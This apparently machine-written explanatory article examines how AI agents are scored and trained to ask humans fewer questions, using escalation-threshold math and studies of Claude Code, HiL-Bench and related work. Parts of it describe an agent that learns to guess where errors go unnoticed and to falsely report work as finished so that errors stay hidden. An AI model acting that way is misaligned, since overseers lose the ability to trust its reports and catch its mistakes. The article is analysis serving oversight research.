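# Optimizing AI agents to minimize human interventions

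## Fewer human interventions as a goal for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. It plans, acts, checks the result and adjusts its plan, repeating this until it finishes or needs a person, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a message. In a post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that files expenses from a business trip. The agent reads each photo of a receipt, picks out the vendor and the amount, assigns a category and files the claim in the employer's expense system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap and the agent lacks the figure for the cap, it may pause to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive.

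That pause is an intervention, meaning any point at which a human enters the agent's work. The agent starts some interventions itself, by asking a clarifying question when the request is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, by requesting approval before acting, or by handing over the whole case. Escalation is the general word for the agent's decision to involve a human in these ways instead of acting alone. Humans start other interventions by interrupting the agent, correcting it or taking over the work. Permission prompts don't fit clearly into either group, because the software around the agent often forces them however sure the agent is.

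People who run agents usually divide the number of interventions by the amount of work, which gives an intervention rate. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives one version per task and one per step:

$$\text{InterventionRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i \qquad \text{InterventionsPerStep} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $h_i$ indicates whether a supervisor intervened on task $i$, $H_i$ is the number of interventions, and $T_i$ is the number of steps the agent took. The choice of denominator matters because an agent that splits the same task into twice as many steps halves its interventions per step without reducing the supervisor's work. Both this work and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) list the intervention rate among safety metrics, next to the rate of policy violations. This grouping is odd because a policy violation is always bad, while an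 intervention sometimes prevents harm.

### Why a low count is attractive

Human attention is scarce, and agents use a lot of it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, attributes 80% of session delays to agents waiting for human input. Idle agents may not matter much, though. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the company's paper never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business.

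The better argument for fewer interventions is that needless requests make people less attentive to the ones that matter. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing a single prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, however, so they do examine some requests closely. This evidence suggests that people might supervise an agent more closely if it asked less often.

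A high number of human interventions is weak evidence of human control. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked on a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. 86% of the time, they chose the option that the researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favor. Counting interventions gives a consultation in which the human accepts the agent's favored option the same weight as one in which the human changes the outcome.

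### Three ways a count can fall

Suppose the expense agent stops three times per trip to ask what amount a blurry receipt shows, whether to go on to the next receipt, and whether a restaurant bill was for a client dinner or a private one. A newer model might read the blurry receipt correctly, so the agent no longer needs to ask. The developer might stop the agent from asking whether to continue, a question nobody needed. Or the agent might stop asking about the dinner and wrongly assume a client was there, so the company pays for a private meal.

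In each case the count drops from three to two, and nobody can tell from the count which change took place. Asking whether to continue was an unnecessary escalation, a case the agent put to a human but could have handled correctly itself. The silent assumption about the dinner was a missed escalation, a case the agent handled alone but needed a human for. Telling them apart requires judging, case by case, whether the agent needed the human. Precision and recall of escalation are based on that judgment, which isn't always easy. In Anthropic's example, the question about fetching the expense policy could be considered necessary or unnecessary, since many assistants would simply open the file.

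The errors also differ in how soon people notice them. A needless question annoys someone at once, but a wrong assumption about a dinner may not be discovered until an audit, if at all. How soon an error is found depends largely on whether anyone checks the result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) contrasts coding assistants, where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, with customer-service chatbots and unattended workflows, where the agent's output is the final action and its errors directly become failures.

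The number of interventions can also drop without any change in the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and defines its levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Changing the user's role from approver to observer removes most approvals, both needed and unneeded. Anthropic made a similar change in August 2026, when it replaced manual approval with an automated check as the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. In its test, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the human testers blocked 13.6%, so losing the manual approvals may do no harm. The evidence for this is the test result, and the drop in interventions doesn't add to it.

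### Where the goal enters

Fewer interventions can become a goal during training. Developers score an agent's attempts and reinforce the behavior that scores well, so if each question lowers the score, the agent learns to ask less. Training can also encourage an agent to pause. Anthropic, for example, builds ambiguous scenarios for Claude and reinforces the choice to pause.

Another way to reduce interventions is through the standing instruction, the text an agent receives before every task. It can tell the agent to make reasonable assumptions and finish without bothering the user, which requires no training run. Software settings can have the same effect. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, describes a release of July 1, 2026 that gave users about 60 seconds to answer the agent's question, after which the agent could continue without direction, even if the user had only stepped away.

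Reducing interventions is also a business target. The consultancy VirtusLab suggests planning with an *Agent Autonomy Score*, the share of tasks an agent completes without human intervention. At a score of 70%, a developer running ten tasks at once should expect to step in on three. VirtusLab's suggested definition of an intervention includes both answering a clarifying question and editing the agent's code by hand. An agent that asks one good question and then gets everything right therefore scores no better on that task than an agent whose code the developer had to repair.

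*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) sets a more careful target. It counts human approvals only on tasks the agent completes, and also measures the share of tasks completed with at most $k$ approvals, which an agent can't improve by giving up early. The setting also helps because, unlike with clarifying questions, an explicit security policy determines which actions need approval. A planner that finds a compliant route therefore removes the need for approval as well as the request.

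### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzed millions of interactions with Claude, both in Claude Code and through the API that other companies use to build agents. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled.

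Among Claude Code users at large, manual approvals fell and interruptions rose with experience, so an intervention rate for these users could go up or down depending on which of the two it counts. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted Claude in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions (a turn is one stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping). Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets Claude work without approvals watches and steps in when something looks wrong. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, and the product's default settings at the time pushed newcomers toward manual approval.

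The study also tracked how long Claude works before it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, and the rise was smooth across model releases. If better models alone had driven it, each launch should have produced a jump. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed.

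Claude's own questions became more frequent as tasks got harder. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and its stops increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. A flat limit on questions would therefore bind hardest on the most difficult work. To find out why the stops happened, the company had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions into groups. The most common were these:

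| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why humans interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical context it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude hung, took too long or did too much | 17% |
| To ask what an unclear request meant | 13% | They could manage the rest without Claude | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access it did not have | 12% | They preferred to do the next step by hand | 7% |
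| To have an action confirmed first | 11% | They now wanted something different from the task | 5% |

Some of these stops are hard to object to. For example, even a highly skilled agent has to stop when it needs a password it has no right to know. The largest group, choices between approaches, is more debatable because it must include both decisions the user cares about and decisions Claude could have settled. Users' reasons for stopping Claude are just as mixed. An earlier question might have drawn out some of the missing context, but users who stop Claude because it has already helped enough aren't correcting a fault.

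Anthropic takes the rise in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some calibration, meaning that how sure it is partly matches how often it is right. But Anthropic warns that Claude may stop in the wrong places or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect the numbers. One of these is Plan Mode, in which Claude presents a whole plan for approval before it starts.

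### What the success rate adds

The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 could fit any of the three explanations on its own, but the success rate helps narrow them down. If Claude had mainly stopped asking questions it needed to ask, more of its guesses should have been wrong, and success should have dropped on the hardest tasks, where it asks most. Instead, success on those tasks doubled. Much of the fall therefore probably came from a more capable agent or from fewer needless interruptions. The study deserves credit for reporting both numbers.

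That still leaves room for missed escalations. Suppose that 20 of 100 hard tasks contain a decision only the user can make. In August the agent asks about all 20 and completes 30 of the 100 tasks correctly. By December it asks about only 10 and guesses on the other 10, and five of those guesses ruin the task. But it now completes 60 tasks correctly because it has become much better at programming. Interventions have fallen and success has doubled, even though five tasks failed because the agent didn't ask a question it would have asked in August.

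The two real figures are also hard to compare, because the success rate covers only the most difficult of four classes of task, while the intervention figure is an average per session. Claude both sorted the tasks into classes and judged success, and a wrong guess that nobody noticed during the session can easily look like a success in the record. Anthropic also says that users were granting Claude more autonomy over the period, so part of the fall in interventions may be due to staff no longer stepping in where they once would have. The company concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. That may well be true on average, but it doesn't show which interventions to remove.

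### Later figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* extends the internal data to May 2026. The rate at which staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over mid-task had been falling steadily for a year, including on the most complex and open-ended work. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. The report does not update the earlier figure of 3.3 interventions per session.

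Its two trends are also not fully independent, because a session counts as a success only if a Claude model judges that the agent clearly succeeded without requiring corrections. Fewer corrections therefore raise the success rate more or less by definition. If staff corrected the agent less because they had stopped looking closely, both numbers could improve, provided the judge found nothing wrong in the record. Claude also determined whether tasks were successful in the February study, but the note on method gives no further detail, so the earlier pair of figures may have the same overlap.

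*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, uses a stricter test of success. A session counts as a "verified success" only if it has a favorable verdict from the judge and at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. Claude took around 10 actions per human prompt on average, but about 5 in typical novice sessions and 12 in expert ones. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. A firm could thus cut its human prompts per action by more than half by having experts run the sessions instead of novices. The study did not follow the code after the session ended, when many wrong guesses would come to light.

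## How a penalty on asking changes when an agent asks

Whether the expense agent should ask about the restaurant bill depends on how likely its guess is to be right and how much worse a wrong guess would be than a question. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) turns this comparison into an escalation threshold. An agent should act if its probability of being right is above the threshold and escalate if it is below. A penalty on asking lowers that threshold.

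### The rule for a single decision

Let $p$ be the agent's chance of being right. Escalating costs $c_\ell$, mostly the human's time. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and $c_w$ if it is wrong, where $c_w$ is larger than $c_\ell$. An agent that acts is wrong with probability $1-p$, so acting costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average. Escalating costs $c_\ell$ whatever $p$ is, and is therefore cheaper when

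$$c_\ell < (1-p)\,c_w \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

Suppose the penalty is 1 for asking a question and 4 for a wrong expense claim. The agent should then ask when its confidence is below $1 - 1/4$, or 75%. If it is 60% sure that the dinner was with a client, the expected penalty for acting is $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$, so it should ask. If it is 90% sure, the expected penalty for acting is only 0.4, which is 0.6 less than the penalty for asking, so it should act.

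This derivation assumes that the agent is perfectly calibrated, that the human's answer is always right, that the penalties are known and fixed, and that asking now has no effect on later decisions. Calibration can be slightly less than perfect, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, for a similar rule, that the estimated probability only has to be on the same side of the threshold as the true one. If the threshold is 80%, the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%.

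*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives a similar rule for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. If the penalty is 1 for an error and $c$ for declining, the system should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above $1-c$, answer "no" when it is below $c$, and decline in between. Chow described a system's performance by its error rate and its rejection rate together, because a system can usually lower either one by raising the other. An agent's intervention rate corresponds to the rejection rate and leaves out errors.

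### When the human may be wrong

If the human is right only with probability $q$, escalating still leaves an expected error cost of $(1-q)\,c_w$, so the threshold drops to $q - c_\ell/c_w$. In the expense example, the threshold drops from 75% to 65% if the human is right 90% of the time. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this version of the threshold for an agent that hands its work to a stronger model.

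Research on learning to defer, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces to Madras and colleagues, assumes that experts can be wrong. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show that if asking is free, a model should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model is. They also argue that a model should learn its task and when to defer together, rather than learning its task first. In their example, an expert handles the larger of two groups of cases perfectly, and a simple model can't fit both groups. A model trained on all the cases does badly on both groups, but one that also learns what to defer during training can leave the larger group to the expert and get good at the smaller one.

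The value of $q$ has to reflect how the human answers this agent's questions, given the way the agent asks them. If people mostly confirm the agent's guess, as the analysts in Anthropic's experiment did, $q$ is close to $p$, and asking takes time without preventing many errors.

### Adding a penalty

If the developer wants fewer interventions and subtracts 2 from the agent's score for each escalation, a question lowers the agent's score by 3 instead of 1, and the threshold for acting without asking falls to $1 - 3/4$, or 25%. The company still loses 1 from a question and 4 from a wrong claim, because the penalty exists only in the score. An agent that is 60% sure about the dinner now acts, and the company loses 1.6 on average instead of the 1 it would lose from a question.

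Over 100 such decisions, the agent goes from asking 100 questions to asking none, its wrong claims rise from 0 to 40, and the company's total cost rises from 100 to 160. Each action costs the company more when the agent is less sure. At 30% sure, the agent still acts, at an expected cost of 2.8. A penalty of 3 lowers the threshold to zero, so the agent never asks.

Some penalty can still be right. If the score counts errors but not human time, the best policy is to ask about everything that isn't certain, and a penalty of 1 puts the threshold back at 75%. Questions may also do more harm than the minutes they take, because needless ones can make people less attentive to later ones, as in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands. The disagreement is therefore about the size of the penalty. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which tests limits on how often agents may interrupt users, gives agents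 a reward from 0 to 1 and subtracts 0.03 for each unit of the user's attention they use. A question that uses one unit is worth asking if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.03. That penalty might be sensible for a clothing exchange but far too high for a decision that could ruin someone's trip.

Developers can also set the threshold from the other side, by changing the price of errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes tests that tell the model how confident it should be before answering. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points, answering pays when

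$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading sets the penalty $\lambda$ to 0, so a guess can never lower the score and the model should always answer. The penalty also sets the threshold in training. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, which fixes the threshold at 50%, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. A developer who picks 1 because it is a round number is still training the model to answer when it is only 50% confident.

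### Errors that nobody notices

The threshold can fall without any penalty on asking. Suppose a wrong claim affects the agent's score only if someone notices it, which happens with probability $d$. As far as the score is concerned, a wrong claim then costs $d\,c_w$ on average. With a penalty of $k$ per question, the threshold becomes

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{c_\ell + k}{d\,c_w}$$

and the agent never asks if this is zero or less. The table applies the formula to the expense example.

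| What the score includes | Cost of asking | Average cost of a wrong action | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All costs | 1 | 4 | 75% |
| All costs, but only half of the errors | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| All costs, plus a penalty of 2 per question | 3 | 4 | 25% |
| Penalty of 2, and only half of the errors | 3 | 2 | Never asks |
| Only the penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 | Never asks |

If people notice only half of the errors, an agent that is 60% sure guesses, because guessing lowers its score by 0.8 on average, while asking lowers it by 1. The company's average loss from the guess is still 1.6. If people notice only a quarter of the errors, the agent never asks, even though nobody has added a penalty for questions. It also never asks in the last row, where the score counts only interventions, however confident it is.

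An agent that can tell which errors people are likely to notice would score highest by asking only when an error would probably be noticed and guessing otherwise. Falsely reporting that the work is finished can keep an error hidden for longer.

Economists have studied the same problem in incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider workers who divide their attention between work the employer can measure and work it can't. If schools pay teachers according to test scores, for example, teachers may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In one of the paper's models, a homeowner hires a contractor whose attention to detail can't be measured, though the job is worthless without it. The best contract then pays a fixed wage, with no bonus for measurable things like finishing on time. The contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed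 wage and doesn't mind how to divide it, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible split. Any bonus for speed, however small, draws all of the contractor's attention to speed.

Human interventions are easy to count, but an agent's success at recognizing cases that need a human is hard to measure. By analogy with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a developer who can't detect missed escalations should leave the intervention count out of the score entirely, but the analogy is imperfect. In the model, effort on one part of the job takes effort away from the other, while an agent that gets better at reading receipts asks fewer questions without getting any worse at spotting doubtful cases. Workers in the model also do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay, and whether an agent does anything comparable depends on its earlier training. Holmstrom and Milgrom also observed that factory employers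 who pay by the piece often check quality carefully, and this applies more readily to agents.

### Overconfidence

If an agent overestimates its chance of being right by $\mu$, it acts whenever $p + \mu$ is above the threshold $\tau$, so its effective threshold is $\tau - \mu$. An overestimate of 20 percentage points lowers a threshold of 75% to 55%, and the penalized threshold of 25% to 5%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a bias in either direction raises the average loss, and they also found widely varying thresholds in eight language models. An agent that underestimates itself by 20 points asks too often, and a penalty of 0.8 per question would restore the correct threshold of 75%.

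Coding agents, at least, have tended to err the other way, toward overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then had a separate agent running on the same model estimate whether each solution was correct. The last column shows what would happen to a 75% threshold if the bias were the same on every task.

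| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Effective threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 20% |

The bias varied across tasks. A worse problem is that the estimates were nearly as high for failed solutions as for successful ones. A developer can correct an average bias by scaling the estimates down, but that doesn't reveal which solutions are wrong. Suppose the corrected estimate for GPT-5.2-Codex were 35% on every task. With the costs from the expense example, the agent would ask about every task, at a cost of 1 each. A penalty of 2 for asking would make it act on every task without asking, at an average cost of 2.6. When an agent can't tell its good work from its bad work, a modest change in the penalty can switch it from always asking to never asking.

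The timing of the estimate matters too. The reviewing agent's average estimate for Claude's unfinished work fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and the drop was about as large for attempts that succeeded as for those that failed. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped more, cutting the share of failed solutions with an estimate of 70% or higher from 72% to 45% across the three models.

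All three models have newer successors, so the size of these gaps may have changed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found overconfidence in every model it tested on 1,140 Python tasks. The overconfidence trended downward among Claude models but not among GPT or Llama models. Shaikh proves a bound on the extra loss from a threshold rule in terms of the agent's calibration error, and concludes that better calibration helps more than a cleverer rule for handing over.

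### Stating a price and training on it

The threshold describes what an agent should do to get the best score, but a model that only reads about the penalty in its instructions may behave quite differently. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on multiple-choice questions, which the models could answer themselves or pass to an expert with a stated accuracy and penalty. A right answer earned 1 point. At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer left the model with at most −0.5, which is worse than answering wrongly on its own. The models still consulted the expert between 21% and 94% of the time.

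Raising the penalty for waiting from 0 to 0.1 points should have reduced requests by 10 to 16 percentage points, but in four of the seven models it increased them by 12 to 14. Merely stating that the expert replies after 0 seconds, with no penalty, increased requests in five models. Perhaps any mention of waiting draws attention to the option of asking. All seven models asked more when they were less confident, but they adjusted poorly to the penalties.

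Fine-tuning three of the models on such choices brought them closer to the rule and cut the points they lost through bad decisions by 59% to 87%. A sentence in the standing instructions about the penalty for interrupting may therefore have little effect, or the wrong one, while the same penalty in training can change behavior a lot.

*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026), which trains small models to call on outside computation, describes how a penalty on requests can suppress useful ones during reinforcement learning. The method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For example, an agent might make six attempts at a decision that it guesses right 60% of the time. Five attempts guess, and three of them are right, for 1 point each. The sixth asks, gets the answer right and incurs the penalty. If the penalty is 0.3, the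 sixth attempt scores 0.7 against a group average of 0.62, and training encourages asking. If the penalty is 0.5, it scores 0.5 against an average of 0.58, and training discourages asking even though the attempt succeeded. The switch happens at a penalty of 0.4, which is also where the rule's threshold falls to 60% when an error loses 1 point.

### Many steps and a fixed budget

A longer task involves many decisions, and help with one of them changes how much help the agent needs later. Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, extend the rule to this case. The agent earns 1 point for completing the task and loses $r$ for each request, so its expected score is its chance of success minus $r$ times the expected number of requests. If asking now raises the chance of success by $\Delta p$ and the expected number of requests, including this one, by $\Delta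 M$, the agent should ask when

$$r < \frac{\Delta p}{\Delta M}$$

Min and colleagues define $\Delta M$ slightly differently. They multiply each number of requests by the matching chance of success before subtracting, but the plain difference follows from the score. For a single decision and a helper who is always right, $\Delta p$ is $1-p$ and $\Delta M$ is 1, which gives the earlier rule with an error cost of 1.

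Suppose a question raises the chance of success from 50% to 70%. If it has no effect on later requests, it is worth asking when the penalty per request is below 0.2. If it also saves half a request later, on average, $\Delta M$ is 0.5 and the limit rises to 0.4. If it instead leads to another request, the limit falls to 0.1.

Developers may not know what $r$ should be, but they may know how many requests per task they can handle. The method uses that limit to find $r$. The researchers first run the agent many times with help arriving at random, and record which situations lead to which others with and without help. For any trial value of $r$, they can then calculate the best policy and how many requests it would make. They raise $r$ if the number is over the limit and lower it if there is room to spare. This search takes minutes and needs no further runs of the agent. Finally, they train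 a model to make the same choices as the policy they found. The resulting $r$ reflects how scarce help is, but it doesn't show whether the limit was sensible.

A simpler approach is for the agent to ask for help whenever its chance of success, as estimated by a model from the current situation, drops below a threshold. Min and colleagues tried this and found that it often did worse than asking at random. Help raises the estimate above the threshold, so the original agent takes over, gets stuck and asks again. With GPT-4o mini doing the task and GPT-4o helping, the threshold led to 45% success with 2.5 requests per task, while random requests led to 48% with 1.2. The threshold did better in some other setups, but a low estimate doesn't show whether one step of help would make a lasting difference.

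The main experiments used a small Llama model on household tasks in a text simulation, where people give ambiguous hints and objects may move. These are the results on the harder set of tasks:

| When the agent got help | Success | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 0 |
| At every step | 67.5% | 7.8 |
| At random, 10% of steps | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| Below a difficulty threshold | 42.5% | 1.0 |
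| Trained policy, high $r$ | 47.5% | 0.4 |
| Trained policy, medium $r$ | 62.5% | 1.0 |
| Trained policy, low $r$ | 60% | 2.2 |

One well-placed request per task brought most of the benefit of constant help. Going from the medium to the high penalty cut requests by more than half but lowered success by 15 percentage points, so a team that looked only at requests would have preferred the worse agent. With 40 test tasks, 15 points is six tasks, and the difference in success between the medium and low penalties is one task. The method also kept to its request budget less closely when the penalty was low, predicting 1.1 requests per task where the agent made 2.2.

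The helpers in these experiments were mostly stronger models and a search procedure that tries out several possible actions. They took over steps of the task, whereas a person might answer a question about what they want. Unlike people, these helpers don't get tired or start approving requests without reading them. So the experiments are good evidence that the timing of help matters, but weak evidence about how many requests a human should get.

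### Several agents and one human

If one person supervises several agents, each question can delay the answers to others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) replaces the single penalty for asking with separate penalties for notifying the human, for the time the human spends answering, and for every period that a task remains unfinished. Its agents can also search existing records for the missing information, but each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed, so at some point it becomes better to ask. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the records contain the information, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. If that fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if both fail, the third has a 10% chance.

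In this model, an agent's own uncertainty isn't enough to decide when to ask. An agent with other work to do may do better by asking early, since it can keep working while the human answers and withdraw the question if a search succeeds first. The agents' questions also can't be ranked one at a time, because the best order depends on everything in the queue. Across 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays each other reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. Wang and colleagues assume that the human always answers correctly and that the probabilities are known, so the savings in practice may be smaller. Still, a flat penalty per question is the same whether the question interrupts an idle manager or holds up five other agents.

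## Asking fewer clarifying questions and guessing instead

Agents can learn to guess even if nobody penalizes them for asking questions. Many ordinary tests reward guessing because they never include situations where a question would help.

### Why guessing pays in tests and training

Most coding benchmarks give the agent complete instructions and score only the finished work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores the same as one that would have asked about it. The guessing agent can easily score higher, because right-or-wrong grading never penalizes a guess and a test with nobody to answer questions gives no credit for asking. Training on such scores therefore favors guessing.

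Human ratings may also push models to guess instead of asking. Developers often train models on the preferences of raters, who see a conversation so far and rank several possible next replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this makes raters favor a complete answer over a question, even if the answer rests on an assumption the user never made. They didn't measure how raters choose. They tested a remedy that ranks each reply by how the conversation turns out after the user responds.

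For example, suppose five people ask the same question about football, and three mean soccer while two mean the American game. A direct answer about soccer satisfies three of them. Asking which sport they mean and then answering accordingly satisfies all five, so the method ranks the question higher. If all five meant soccer, both replies would satisfy everyone, and the method would choose the direct answer so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly. Training on these rankings instead of ordinary preference labels improved the final answers of three small open models by 4 to 5% and their decisions about whether to ask by 3%. The users were simulated, and the questions were short and factual. The result makes it plausible that raters' limited view contributes to guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in large commercial models comes from raters.

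Later evidence suggests that people do like questions when they see the whole exchange. In *Is That Clear?*, a November 2026 experiment by Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, people whose assistant asked questions first rated their satisfaction at 5.3 out of 7, against 4.9 for people who got an answer immediately. Nobody rated a question without seeing what followed, so the experiment doesn't directly test the speculation about raters.

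### Instructions to keep going

Some developers tell agents to continue when unsure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) includes a sample instruction to be "extremely biased for action" and to make a change even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. OpenAI had noticed that the model sometimes stopped long tasks early, and wrote the instruction to prevent this and to cut unnecessary follow-up questions. Under the instruction, if a user asks whether a change is a good idea and the model thinks it is, the model should make the change without waiting for the user to say "please do it."

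That is a reasonable complaint about an agent, but an instruction against ending the turn is a broad remedy. It discourages the agent from asking what the user meant as well as from asking whether to continue, because both questions end the turn early. The guide does call for questions in some cases. Its sample instructions for a restaurant-booking tool tell the model to ask for a missing name or time and never to guess one.

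OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* has a similar prompt for coding agents. It tells the agent to make reasonable assumptions and not to end its turn with clarifications "unless truly blocked," but to stop immediately and ask if it notices unexpected changes it didn't make. OpenAI optimized this prompt on internal tests that included a measure of bias for action. It recommends that developers who run their own tests increase the agent's autonomy further, but adds that "in actual usage more clarification may be desirable." This is direct evidence that tests and real work call for different amounts of asking. A developer who chooses a prompt by its test score will tend to get an agent that asks too few questions for its users.

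More recent advice is milder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* has the model ask when the missing information "would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk." This is much closer to the escalation threshold because it considers the consequences of a wrong guess. OpenAI also says it designed GPT-6 Astra to be a better collaborator, which makes it more likely to ask.

### HiL-Bench

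Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built HiL-Bench to test what agents do when instructions are incomplete and someone is available to answer questions. It has 300 tasks from two existing benchmarks, half involving software and half database questions. They picked tasks that leading models could usually solve, and annotators then planted three to five gaps in each. About 42% of the gaps are missing information, 36% ambiguous requests and 22% contradictions. For example, one database question asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

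The agent can use a tool to ask a simulated human questions. A language model compares each question with a list of the planted gaps and returns the matching answer, or "irrelevant question" if nothing matches. Vague questions count as irrelevant, and one question can resolve at most one gap. In a comparison with human judgments, the language model accepted 91% of the questions that deserved an answer. Rejecting the other 9% makes agents look slightly worse than they are.

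Each task also had to pass two checks. The reference models could solve it no more than 5% of the time without the question tool, which rules out tasks that an agent can solve by guessing. With all the answers supplied, at least one model had to solve it close to 90% of the time, which rules out tasks that are too hard. To prevent guessing, annotators also couldn't use gaps that an experienced developer would fill with a standard default, such as three retries.

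Many of the gaps only become visible once the agent starts working. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description and the question tool.

The table gives the main results. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that hit a gap |
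|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
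| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

The large drop in solved tasks overstates how bad the agents' judgment is, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with an independent 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in only 41% of attempts. The share of gaps resolved is a fairer measure of asking, and by that measure Claude and Gemini did reasonably well on database tasks. On software tasks, every model missed most of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues think this is because models have learned so many common programming patterns that they can always make a confident guess.

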